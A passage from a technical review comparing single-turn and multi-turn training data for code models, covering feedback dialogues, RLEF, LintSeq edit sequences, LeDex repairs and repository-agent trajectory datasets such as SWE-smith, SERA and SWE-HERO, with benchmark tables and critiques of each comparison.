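| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 40.1 |

In the first column, feedback appears to raise GPT-4o's score by 6.1 points, but at an equal budget it lowers the score by 4.5. The two Llama models gained a little from feedback, while the 8B version lost a point. At an equal budget, feedback helps GPT-4o only when prompts make it reason about the problem again after a failure.

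Extra turns can be worse than fresh attempts because a model tends to keep its first approach. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that untrained Llama models often returned the same program even when the feedback pointed out its errors. On contest problems, the first approach is often the wrong algorithm, which debugging can't fix. More detailed feedback didn't help either. Llama 3.1 70B solved 29.5% of problems when it was given the failed tests and 26.5% when it was also given the values of variables during the run.

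Comparisons that give models unequal numbers of attempts are easy to find. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) reports that some open models matched or exceeded GPT-4's single-turn performance once they received full test results, but the open models had several attempts and GPT-4 had one. The results may still be useful to someone choosing a cheap model, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

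The number of programs is a rough measure of compute. On a third turn, the model has to reread the first two programs and their test results, whereas on a fresh attempt it reads only the problem. But a dialogue ends as soon as the public tests pass, so it often uses fewer than three programs. Repository agents spend most turns reading files or running commands, so a budget in tokens or money makes more sense for them, though the Blender comparison had none.

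### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own successful attempts. For each CodeContests training problem, they sampled 200 dialogues of up to three programs, adding reasoning prompts after failures. They kept the dialogues whose final program passed all tests and deleted the added prompts so that the model would learn to reason without them.

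They then separated dialogues in which the first program succeeded from those that needed more attempts, and trained on each set. This is a direct comparison of the two formats, with the same model as teacher and student. All the students in the table had up to three turns per problem at test time.

| Fine-tuning data | 1@3 | 10@30 | 100@300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| Human solutions | 16.6 | 33.6 | 44.9 |
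| Single-turn, code only | 26.8 | 47.5 | 58.3 |
| Multi-turn, code only | 29.1 | 50.1 | 60.0 |
| Both, code only | 28.9 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| Multi-turn, with reasoning | 29.7 | 50.5 | 61.1 |

Multi-turn data beat single-turn data by about two points at every budget. The loss covered only the last response in each dialogue, so each of the 160,600 multi-turn and 177,475 single-turn records supplied one trained answer. This makes the amount of trained text unusually well matched. The sets differ in the context before the answer, which in the multi-turn set includes a failed program and its test results.

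The comparison isn't perfectly matched. Before the researchers removed near-duplicates, the multi-turn set included 1,105 problems that the model had never solved with its first program, so its problems were probably harder on average. The multi-turn run also took about twice as many training steps, because the researchers filled each batch by total length, including the context. The two-point difference amounts to only three or four of the 165 problems, and it comes from one training run per dataset.

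The source of the solutions affected the score much more than the format. Fine-tuning on human solutions lowered the 1@3 score by 7.5 points, while fine-tuning on the model's own single-turn solutions raised it by 2.7. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated code in the human set and the lack of explanation around the programs. Including reasoning added only 0.6 points, far less than Shen and colleagues found with repository trajectories.

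The headline gain from 24.1 to 29.7 also needs some caution, because those runs used a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. At a low temperature, the model scored 29.5 with three turns before fine-tuning, so for a single submission, changing the temperature raised the score about as much as fine-tuning did. The gain at 300 programs is harder to dismiss, because randomness is useful when the model generates that many.

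Without feedback, the multi-turn student's 1@3 score rose from 24.1 to 26.2, a smaller gain than with feedback. Its scores on other one-shot benchmarks barely changed, going from 71.8% to 72.1% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more test cases, and from 34.2% to 35.1% on LiveCodeBench.

Gehring and colleagues gained less from a similar method. They fine-tuned 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models on 313,639 successful dialogues from the 70B model. They again computed the loss only on the last response, which worked slightly better than training on every response. On the test set, the 8B model's 1@3 score fell from 10.5 to 10.0 and the 70B model's from 27.5 to 27.2. Both models improved by less than two points on the validation problems, but the researchers had used those problems to choose the training settings. They tested at a low temperature, which may explain much of the difference from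 the other study, though they also collected their dialogues without reasoning prompts.

A later paper, *Beyond Code Pairs* (2025), found mixed results for translating code between languages. It split its dialogues into separate question-and-solution pairs, which gave many more records. Translation from Fortran to C++ benefited more from the whole dialogues, but translation from C++ to CUDA, a language for graphics processors, seems to have done better with the pairs.

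### Single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning

The main experiment in *RLEF* compares the formats under reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence about which data are better for SFT. In the multi-turn version, the model writes up to three programs per problem and receives the public test results after each failure. In the single-turn version, it writes one program and gets no feedback. Both versions use the CodeContests training problems and give a reward of 1 if the final program passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.

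The table gives test-set scores for one submission from up to three programs, so the budgets are equal across the columns.

| Model | Training | Independent programs | Turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Single-turn | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B | Multi-turn | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B | Single-turn | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B | Multi-turn | 30.3 | 40.1 |

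Models that get feedback did clearly better with multi-turn than with single-turn training, by 5.1 points at 8B and 7.2 at 70B. The advantage is less clear for independent programs, where the multi-turn 70B model scored 3 points higher than the single-turn one on the test set but 2.5 points lower on the validation set.

Single-turn training also improved the 70B model's multi-turn performance. Its score with feedback rose by 5.4 points, over 40% of the gain from multi-turn training, although its training had not included revising programs. The 8B model gained only 0.4 points. Gehring and colleagues attribute the transfer to the 70B model's existing, if weak, ability to work over several turns. *CodeIF-Bench* (2025) reports a consistent result from a small SFT experiment, in which a 7B Qwen coding model performed worse on multi-turn tasks after fine-tuning on 6,500 single-turn examples. A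 model that can already use feedback may need only better programming skills, while a weaker model may need training in both programming and using feedback.

The gain also depended on what the feedback contained. When trained to write three programs without seeing any test results, the 8B model scored 10.9, the same as after single-turn training and 5.1 points below the version trained with feedback. The finished models also repaired far fewer programs when given test results from unrelated problems. So the models used the feedback, and the gain didn't come just from having two more tries.

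With the same dialogue format, SFT did not change the 70B model's score, while reinforcement learning raised it by 12.6 points. The same model had generated the successful dialogues, so imitating them may have taught it little that it couldn't already do. Reinforcement learning also penalised the model's failures, including failed repairs. Imitating a much stronger teacher didn't help the 8B student either, which suggests that a correct final answer alone teaches a model little about how to use feedback.

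## Training on recorded revisions

Several experiments train models on successive versions of one program, sometimes with an error message or an explanation. These records are simpler than repository trajectories, which mix revising with a lot of searching and so can't isolate how much a student model learns from the revisions. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, but the experiments still help separate the effect of learning to revise from the effect of training on better finished programs.

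### Finished programs rewritten as edits

*Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) synthesizes a series of versions from a finished program, using an algorithm called LintSeq. LintSeq deletes a random line, runs a linter (a tool that finds errors in code without running it), and deletes any other lines that now cause errors, until the linter finds no new ones. It repeats this process until the file is empty. Reversing the order of the versions gives a program that grows from an empty file, and the difference between each version and the next is one edit.

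Here is a made-up example with five lines:

```
1  def mean_positive(nums):
2      kept = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
3      if not kept:
4          return 0
5      return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

Suppose LintSeq first deletes line 3. Line 4 now has the wrong indentation, so LintSeq deletes it too, and the remaining three lines pass the linter. If it picks line 2 next, line 5 refers to a variable that no longer exists and has to go. Line 1 follows, because a function needs a body. In forward order, the student sees two edits:

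```diff
@@ -0,0 +1,3 @@
+def mean_positive(nums):
+    kept = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
+    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
@@ -2,0 +3,2 @@
+    if not kept:
+        return 0
```

LintSeq's random deletions determine the order of the edits. The second edit looks like a repair because the function crashes after the first one when no number is positive, but nobody ran the program or noticed a crash. If LintSeq had deleted line 5 first, the last edit would have added the final `return` instead. LintSeq also produces only insertions, so the training data never shows a line being changed or removed. The student writes all the edits in a single response with no observations, which makes this a single-shot pair with an unusual answer format.

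Piterbarg and colleagues took about 88,900 Python tasks with short solutions and made five edit sequences for each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the plain programs and another on the edits, for the same number of training steps. Two tiny models they had pretrained themselves scored higher on HumanEval with the edits, at 12.8% versus 9.1% for the 150M model and 13.4% versus 11.3% for the 400M model. The gains are about six and three problems, and most of the scores have standard errors of two points or more, so either gain could be noise. The 150M model's gain with ten attempts per problem, from 13.5% to 20.6%, is more convincing.

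The table gives HumanEval scores for four larger models, in percent.

| Model | One attempt, programs | One attempt, edits | 50 attempts, programs | 50 attempts, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6B | 15.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 55.5 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 35.2 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 64.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3, 14B | 50.2 | 49.7 | 81.4 | 89.6 |

The average gain for one attempt is 2.3 points here and 4.3 on MBPP, but it shrinks as models get larger. On MBPP it falls from 7.7 points for the smallest model to 1.4 for the largest. The gains with 50 attempts are much bigger because the students trained on edits write more varied programs. The 50-attempt scores come from high temperatures, at which the 150M model solved only 6.4% in one attempt instead of 12.8%.

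Edits also take slightly more tokens than plain programs, since each one has a header giving its position. To adjust for this, Piterbarg and colleagues plot the share of problems solved against total computation instead of the number of attempts. They estimate the computation as

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2\,(N + 2LC)\cdot T \cdot K \cdot M,$$

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, C the context length, T the average number of tokens per sample, K the number of attempts and M the number of problems. The students trained on edits stay ahead after this adjustment.

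Some of the benefit may come from seeing each program written in several different orders, a form of data augmentation. But some orders work better than others. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted lines at random instead of using the linter, the 150M model scored 4.5% rather than 6.4% and the 400M model 6.0% rather than 8.4%, with about as many edits per program. Edits that keep the program valid are probably better steps to write in sequence.

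### Wrong programs with verified fixes

To learn to repair code, a model needs training records that include broken code. For *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) had StarCoder and CodeLlama write solutions to training problems and ran tests to find about 40,800 wrong ones. GPT-3.5 received each wrong program with its error message or failed test, explained the mistake and wrote a fix. The researchers kept 13,735 fixes that passed all the tests. They assumed an explanation was right if the fix worked, and did not check the explanations separately.

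The loss mask excludes the wrong programs, and each fix appears twice, once with the explanation and once without. The training data also include correct first solutions. Jiang and colleagues trained a second copy of CodeLlama-7B only on correct solutions.

The table gives percentage scores when the model explains its mistake and then tries one repair. The share of failures repaired follows from the scores before and after the repair attempt.

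| Training data | HumanEval, first attempt | After repair | Failures repaired | MBPP, first attempt | After repair | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 40.1 | 9 | 38.2 | 43.4 | 8 |
| Correct solutions | 40.1 | 43.9 | 6 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Correct solutions and fixes | 37.0 | 53.0 | 25 | 48.9 | 58.0 | 18 |

Adding the fixes to the training data had little consistent effect on first-attempt scores, which fell by 3.2 points on HumanEval and rose by 2.7 on MBPP. After one repair, the student trained on fixes led the one trained only on correct solutions by 9.1 points on HumanEval and 8.4 on MBPP. That second student repaired a smaller share of its failures than the model without fine-tuning.

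The comparison lacks a baseline in which the student discards the failed program and writes a new one. The paper's pass@1 and pass@10 scores allow a rough estimate of that baseline, assuming that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution. With two independent attempts, the student trained on fixes would solve about 49% of HumanEval and 57% of MBPP. Its repairs beat those figures by perhaps four points on HumanEval and one on MBPP. The student trained only on correct solutions would reach about 51% on HumanEval by starting again, so repair was clearly the worse use of its second attempt.

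The choice of teacher also mattered a lot. When CodeLlama-7B was trained on explanations and fixes it wrote itself, it repaired only 10% of its HumanEval failures and 11% of its MBPP failures. With CodeLlama-34B as the teacher, the figures were 13% and 15%. So a good part of the benefit in the table seems to come from GPT-3.5, which did not write the correct solutions used for the comparison.

### Corrected programs without the history

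Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, kept only the last version of each revised program. They used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B and the MBPP tasks it had failed in all 30 tries. People described what was wrong with one of its programs and made the smallest change that fixed it. The researchers used 44 of these examples to train a second copy of the model to apply written feedback, and this copy then produced working fixes for 78 other tasks.

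They fine-tuned the original model on those 78 tasks and fixed programs, leaving out the wrong versions and the feedback. They also fine-tuned it on other solutions to the same tasks. The test used 100 MBPP tasks:

| Answers in the training data | pass@1, % | pass@10, % |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Fixes written by people | 33 | 68 |
| Fixes written by the second copy | 36 | 68 |

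Training on the model's own corrected programs scored 14 points higher than training on the reference solutions, even though all the answers in the training data were correct. The three-point difference between the two sets of fixes is too small to mean much with so few tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the 14-point gap to how likely the model was to generate such code itself. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and more of the reference solutions had very high perplexity. A small correction leaves most of the model's own style in place, so training has less to change.

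That result is consistent with the CodeContests experiment, in which training on human solutions lowered Llama's score and training on its own solutions raised it. In both cases, the student did better with correct code that resembled its own, even when the training data contained no revisions.

### Revising without knowing whether the answer is wrong

A LeDex student model receives the result of a failed test before it attempts a repair. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder situation, in which the model gets no test result. It writes an answer, is told that there might be an error, and answers again.

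Their closest look at SFT used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the MATH benchmark. The model generated all the training data. One dataset contained real corrections, where the model's first answer was wrong and its second was right. The other paired a wrong answer with any correct answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

| Training data | First answer right, % | Second answer right, % | Wrong to right, % | Right to wrong, % |
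|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections and right-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong-right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong-right and right-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The best result was a gain of 1.8 percentage points between the first and second answers, or nine of the 500 test problems. Even this student corrected barely more wrong answers than the untrained model. The main difference was that it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

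Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is that fine-tuned models tend to leave their first answer unchanged. They measured this by counting the edits needed to turn the first answer into the second and dividing by the combined length of the two. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes made large changes, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small ones and often none. When the training data included pairs in which both answers were right, no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Leaving answers unchanged makes some sense, because more than half of the first answers are right and the model gets no signal about which ones.

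The other cause is that the mistakes in the training data differ from the student's own. The recorded mistakes come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the student got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, even on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting answers it had just written.

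The results for code were similar. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on paired MBPP programs, which raised its success at repairing programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%. When it tried to correct its own HumanEval programs, however, its score fell by 1.8 points, whereas the model without this fine-tuning gained 3.0. These changes amount to only three and five problems, and the repair and self-correction tests use different benchmarks. Still, a 12.5-point improvement in repairing another model's code should have helped at least a little with its own. Reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts produced a gain of 12.2 points between attempts.

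### A placebo for error messages

A student model trained on errors and fixes may improve because it learns from the errors themselves, or only because it learns the format of a second attempt. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a placebo, setting the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The study covers models from 0.5B to 1.5B parameters, but the main training experiment uses only Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. İşcan left its weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

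The real training set had 1,964 examples, each linking a task and a failed program to information about the program's error. For the placebo, İşcan shuffled the error information so that every example got another example's error. The number of examples, the format and the mix of error types stayed the same. An adapter that learns from the errors themselves should therefore beat both the placebo and the model without an adapter.

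The test used 40 tasks that the model had repeatedly failed, with four attempts at each. Attempts three and four could include the student's last failed program and its real error. The model solved eight tasks with the real adapter, eight without an adapter and ten with the placebo. When İşcan put error information in the prompt instead of the weights, the model solved ten tasks with real errors and twelve with an empty block that had the same layout.

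These results don't show that error content is useless. The real adapter and the placebo differed on only four tasks, with the placebo doing better on three and the real adapter on one. İşcan required a lead of four tasks, but even four wins and no losses would give a one-sided p-value of 0.06. İşcan also ran no equivalence test, so the study can't show that the two adapters work equally well. Training loss fell to about 0.002, so the adapters may well have memorised their examples, which came from only 236 tasks. Finally, the model was shown no error in 280 of the 480 attempts.

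LeDex used seven times as many fixes, a larger student model and a test that included easier failures, so its result doesn't conflict with this one. But LeDex had no placebo, such as a student trained on explanations shuffled between programs, which would show how much of the improvement depends on explanations that describe the actual mistake.

### When a revision teaches revising

Recorded revisions are most likely to teach repair when the student is trained to predict the fix from the broken program and evidence of what went wrong. LeDex trains its student this way, and the student repaired about three to four times as large a share of failures as it did after training on correct solutions alone. The fixes also need to be better than the student's own, and the mistakes should resemble those it will make after training. Without test results, supervised fine-tuning on revisions seems to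 teach the student mostly to be cautious.

Revision history adds little for a model that answers only once. LeDex's fixes had no clear effect on first attempts, whereas 78 corrected programs without their history raised CodeGen's score by ten points. A developer with recorded revisions could therefore turn them into single-shot pairs for such a model, and keep the failed versions and test results for an agent that can run its code.

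## Repairing bugs in real repositories

To fix an issue in a real repository, an agent has to find the faulty code before it can revise it. Four projects have trained open models to do this on agent trajectories. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 491 trajectories. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) collected ten times as many by planting bugs in working code. Shen and colleagues trained their SERA models on runs that no test suite had checked. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) generated most of its trajectories without running any code.

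The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified for the largest student in each project.

| System | Trajectories | Teacher | Student | Scaffold | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-agent | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| SERA | about 25,000 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B | SWE-agent | 24.4 | 49.5 |
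| SWE-HERO | about 313,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | not reported | 62.2 |

The four projects measured these gains against the model before fine-tuning. None of them also trained a student on single-shot pairs, so the results show that training on trajectories helps, but not that it helps more than training on pairs.

The rows differ in more than their training data. For example, the SERA student had a context limit of 32,000 tokens, while the SWE-HERO student had a limit of 128,000. With a limit of 64,000, the SERA student's score rises to 54.2%.

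### SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

SWE-Gym contains 2,438 real issues from 11 Python repositories, each with a working copy of the software and its tests. Preparing the copies took about 200 hours of human work. The teacher models attempted the issues in OpenHands, a scaffold with a command line and a file editor. Pan and colleagues kept 491 runs that passed the tests, covering 294 issues. These runs averaged about 19 turns.

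Training nearly tripled the 32B student's resolved rate. Among runs that changed the code, the share that resolved the issue rose from about 8% to 24%. The gain did not come from submitting more patches, since the share of runs that left the code unchanged rose slightly, from 9.5% to 13.8%. The 14B student improved partly by submitting patches more often, as its share of runs without a change fell from 45% to 15%.

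Before training on the 491 trajectories, the same 32B model resolved 3.0% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, in OpenHands and 19.0% in Moatless Tools, a stricter scaffold with a predefined workflow. Training raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score in Moatless. The model may have learned largely how to organise its own work, which a fixed workflow does for it. Training in Moatless raised the score there only to 19.7%, but it used the model's own successful runs rather than those of a stronger model.

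In OpenHands, the fine-tuned student's score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7% when Pan and colleagues added 868 of its own successful runs to the training set. This is a little surprising, because Llama had improved on CodeContests after training on its own solutions. One possible reason for the drop is that a model's successful runs come mostly from easy issues.

SWE-smith avoids the shortage of suitable issues by creating bugs. A language model rewrites a function badly, a script removes a condition or changes an operator, or a model undoes an old fix. Yang and colleagues kept a bug only if it broke a passing test, and then had a language model write an issue describing it. This gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360.

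Their teachers, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful runs per task because too many easy runs had made the student worse. To compare their data with SWE-Gym's, they also trained a student on 500 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It resolved 28.2%, about 8 points more than the SWE-Gym student, so the larger dataset and newer teacher explain only part of SWE-smith's lead. The two students also used different scaffolds, so the 8 points can't all be credited to the tasks.

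The trained student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, still had trouble navigating repositories. Over half of its failures were runs that hit a limit on steps or cost, often before it had edited any source code. In more than a quarter of its runs, it repeated one type of command at least ten times in a row, usually to view more of a file. The teacher did this in under 4% of its runs. When the student submitted a patch on its own, the patch was correct 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the teacher. Those may have been the easier issues, but the figures suggest that searching was a bigger weakness than writing the fix. Changing the scaffold to interrupt the repetition didn't help, so the student probably repeated commands because it didn't know where to look.

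In a small experiment, 7B students closely copied the way their teacher worked. When the issue text included a test that exposed the bug, the teacher did not need to write a script to reproduce it. A student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 test issues, even though none of them included such a test. A student trained on runs with ordinary issue texts tried in 379. The two students resolved nearly the same share of issues, 7.3% and 7.7% respectively, so trying to reproduce bugs more often made little difference for such a weak model.

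### The same data with a newer base model

SWE-smith's gain of 33 points depends heavily on the student's low starting score. Shen and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-32B on 4,776 SWE-smith trajectories, and it resolved 25.3% of issues, up from 24.4% before training. They suspect that Yang and colleagues had unintentionally tuned the method to Qwen2.5.

Qwen3 could still improve a lot from training on trajectories. It reached 30.0% with the same number of SERA trajectories, also from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 38.5% with slightly more from GLM-4.5-Air. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the teacher's effect to GLM's longer and more detailed written reasoning. Much the same dataset can therefore produce a gain of 33 points or 1 point over the untrained model, so the gain is a poor measure of data quality, let alone of the format.

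Qwen3-32B reached 33.5% after training on just 400 SERA trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air and 46.6% after training on 16,000. The smaller set produced about 40% of the larger set's gain, probably because the student quickly learned the scaffold's format and basic routine.

### Training on runs that no test has checked

Rejection sampling with tests works only for software that has good tests and a working test setup. SERA replaces the tests with soft verification, a comparison between two patches by the same teacher:

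1. The teacher gets a repository, a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that the function has a certain type of bug, drawn from a list of 51. It explores the code and makes a change. The function may not have a bug at all, so the change is often a refactoring or an improvement to the documentation.
2. The teacher reads the record of this run and describes the change in the form of a pull request, which is a developer's proposal to change a repository.
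3. Starting again from the original code, the teacher sees only that description and tries to make the same change.
4. A script checks how many lines of the original patch also appear in the new one.

If A is the set of changed lines in the original patch and B the set in the new patch, the score is

$$r = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

If the original patch changes eight lines and the new one contains six of them, r is 0.75. Extra lines in the new patch don't lower r, but a different and equally good solution can have an r close to zero.

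Shen and colleagues trained students on runs selected with different minimum values of r, from no minimum to a perfect match, using up to 7,400 trajectories. The resolved rates stayed within 2.9 points of each other, and stricter selection brought no consistent benefit. Runs from step 1, which have no earlier patch to match, worked about as well. They suggest that a run that ends in a wrong patch can still show how to read an instruction, find the right code and edit it.

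This is good evidence that training trajectories don't all have to be correct, but it doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant. A perfect match means only that the teacher made the same change twice, since no test had checked the original patch. The set with no minimum was also the largest, so it seems to include all the trajectories, both good and bad. The statistical test gave p = 0.066 on what appear to be twelve training runs, too few to rule out a difference of two or three points. Shen and colleagues expect that correct code could matter more once a student has learned the basic skills.

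It is also encouraging that the SERA data did better than SWE-smith's test-checked trajectories with the same teacher and the same number of runs. Passing tests does not guarantee that a run is good. *From Patches to Trajectories* cites audits that found a significant share of passing patches reflected weak tests or leaked solutions, and even a correct patch can come at the end of a run with many bad steps.

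Selection did help in the 3D experiment, but that filter selected for quality as well as success. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) keeps some incorrect repairs in its training data but gives more weight to runs with better outcomes. Discarding every failed run is probably unnecessary when the teacher is strong.

### What the trajectories cost

Trajectories are expensive mainly because the teacher model rereads its growing history at every turn. Shen and colleagues estimate that a typical run takes 35 calls, across which the model writes about 7,700 tokens and rereads about 749,000. A single-shot answer needs one call. Even with discounts for repeated input, they estimate that a SWE-smith trajectory costs $0.52 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including training on it. A SERA trajectory costs $0.09 with GLM-4.5-Air.

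To compare SERA with reinforcement learning, they fitted a curve to the scores of seven SERA datasets of different sizes:

$$y = c - a x^{-b},$$

where y is the resolved rate, x the cost of generating the data and training on them, and c the highest score the curve can approach. The constants a and b set how far below that limit it starts and how quickly it rises. They then read off the cost of matching SkyRL-Agent, a model that started from the same Qwen3-32B and reached 39.4% through reinforcement learning. Its training took 4,601 hours on an H100 processor, or $9,202 at $2 an hour. The curve gives $352 for SERA, which is 26 times cheaper. The estimate is plausible, because measured SERA students scored 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560.

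But this compares the cost of copying a skill with the cost of discovering it. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, already resolved 50.5% of the issues, and the $352 excludes the cost of creating that model. SkyRL-Agent learned from its own attempts, without a teacher. Copying is clearly the better value when a stronger open model exists, but it doesn't help anyone training the strongest model.

Shen and colleagues also report a 57-fold saving over SWE-smith. That figure is less convincing, because it compares a Qwen3 student with a Qwen2.5 student that started about 18 points lower.

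### Separating reading and editing from test results

Ludwig and colleagues made two sets of trajectories with the same teacher and scaffold. For SWE-ZERO, the teacher could search, read and edit files but could not run the software. Every task used the same simple sandbox, so the researchers did not have to set up each repository and could draw on about 150,000 pull requests. They generated over a million runs and removed those in which the teacher tried to execute code, changed nothing or made repeated tool errors. They did not run tests on the patches. The final set has two trajectories per task, about 300,000 in total.

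For SWE-HERO, the teacher worked in a full environment where it could reproduce the bug and run tests. Ludwig and colleagues collected 13,200 trajectories, one per task, including runs that failed to resolve the issue. Most have 20 to 60 turns, compared with 10 to 30 in SWE-ZERO.

The main student trained on SWE-ZERO and then on SWE-HERO, while two other students each trained on only one of the sets. The table gives their resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified, assuming the researchers tested each single-stage student under the conditions it trained in.

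| 32B student or teacher | Cannot run code, % | Can run code, % |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ZERO only | 57.5 | not reported |
| SWE-HERO only | not reported | 55.7 |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 57.7 | 62.2 |
| Teacher | 59.4 | 69.6 |

Adding the SWE-HERO stage raised the score from 57.5% to 62.2%, but the finished student scored only 57.7% when it couldn't run code. The extra training therefore seems to have taught it to use test results while barely improving how it reads and edits code. Scoring the SWE-ZERO student with code execution enabled would settle this, because that student might also benefit from running tests without further training.

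Most of the improvement came from the SWE-ZERO stage, before the student had seen any test results. Pan and colleagues measured 7.0% for the same base model before training, although with an older version of OpenHands and a shorter context. Even if a better setup had doubled or tripled that figure, SWE-ZERO would still have added far more than the 4.7 points from SWE-HERO. The observations in the SWE-ZERO trajectories are search results and file contents, which don't show whether the code works.

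Trajectories with execution may still be good training data. The student trained only on SWE-HERO came within 1.8 points of the one trained on SWE-ZERO, with less than a twentieth as many trajectories. Adding more SWE-ZERO data brought slowly diminishing returns. In a separate test with a 14B student, going from 4,000 to 150,000 pull requests raised the score only from 42.1% to 49.1%. Comparing the value of one trajectory of each kind would require running the teacher on the same 13,200 tasks with and without execution.

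The large SWE-ZERO set was more useful outside Python. Training the student on both sets, rather than on SWE-HERO alone, raised the share of issues it resolved from 30.8% to 44.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 issues in nine other languages. All the training data were in Python, so the wider range of repositories probably helped.

Using test results appears to be the hardest skill for a student to learn from its teacher. Without code execution, the finished student scored within 2 points of its teacher on SWE-bench Verified. Running code added 10.2 points to the teacher's score but only 4.5 to the student's. On the multilingual issues, the student gained 1.9 points, and the 14B version did slightly worse when it could run code. SFT on successful dialogues had also done little to help models use feedback on contest problems.

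This weakens one common argument for trajectories. If most of the gain comes from learning to find and edit code, a model might learn much of that skill from single-shot records too.

### Why a single-shot baseline is hard to define

The repositories in SWE-bench average about 2,900 source files and 364,000 lines of code, according to Pan and colleagues. That is several million tokens, far more than fits in the context window of any of these student models. Someone therefore has to choose the few files that a single-shot prompt can include.

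The simplest choice is to supply the files that the developers changed in the real fix, but that skips the search for those files, the step where SWE-agent-LM-32B most often failed. If the test also supplies them, the student trained on single-shot pairs has a much easier job than an agent.

Supplying only the changed files also teaches models to edit every file in the prompt, because every file in the training examples needed an edit. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) found this in *SWE-RL* and, to prevent it, added relevant but unchanged files to the training prompts.

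A model can also be trained on the separate steps of a fixed workflow. *MCTS-Refined CoT* (2025) does this with 52,068 records, divided almost equally between finding the file, finding the faulty code within it and writing the patch. The student model can then locate the code itself, but only by following the workflow. Comparing it with a trajectory-trained agent would therefore reflect differences in workflow as well as in training format. Kimi-Dev uses both kinds of data, training on such records first to prepare the model for trajectories.

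### Direct patch training in SWE-RL

Wei and colleagues at Meta built the closest match to a model trained on single-shot patches, as a baseline for comparison with reinforcement learning. Starting from pull requests that fixed reported bugs, they gave Llama 3.3 70B the issue, the code and the developers' patch, and it wrote out its reasoning followed by an edit. They discarded edits that were in the wrong format or didn't match the original file, but apparently ran no tests. They then fine-tuned the same Llama model on the remaining examples, along with examples of locating files and general coding and chat data.

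At test time, each model received the correct files and wrote one edit without running anything. The last column is the number of resolved issues divided by the number of correctly formatted answers.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct format, % | Resolved, % | Resolved among correctly formatted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.2 | 5.4 | 44 |
| Untrained, vote among 20 answers | 44.6 | 16.6 | 37 |
| SFT | 96.2 | 29.6 | 31 |
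| Reinforcement learning | 95.6 | 34.8 | 36 |

SFT raised the resolved rate by 24 points, but most of that gain may come from learning the format. Only one in eight of the untrained model's answers was correctly formatted, and 44% of those resolved the issue. After SFT, 31% of correctly formatted answers did. The few correctly formatted answers before training probably came from easier issues, so these results don't show whether the model got better or worse at repairs. Reinforcement learning achieved a resolved rate 5 points higher than SFT with almost the same share of correctly formatted answers, so its advantage must come from better repairs.

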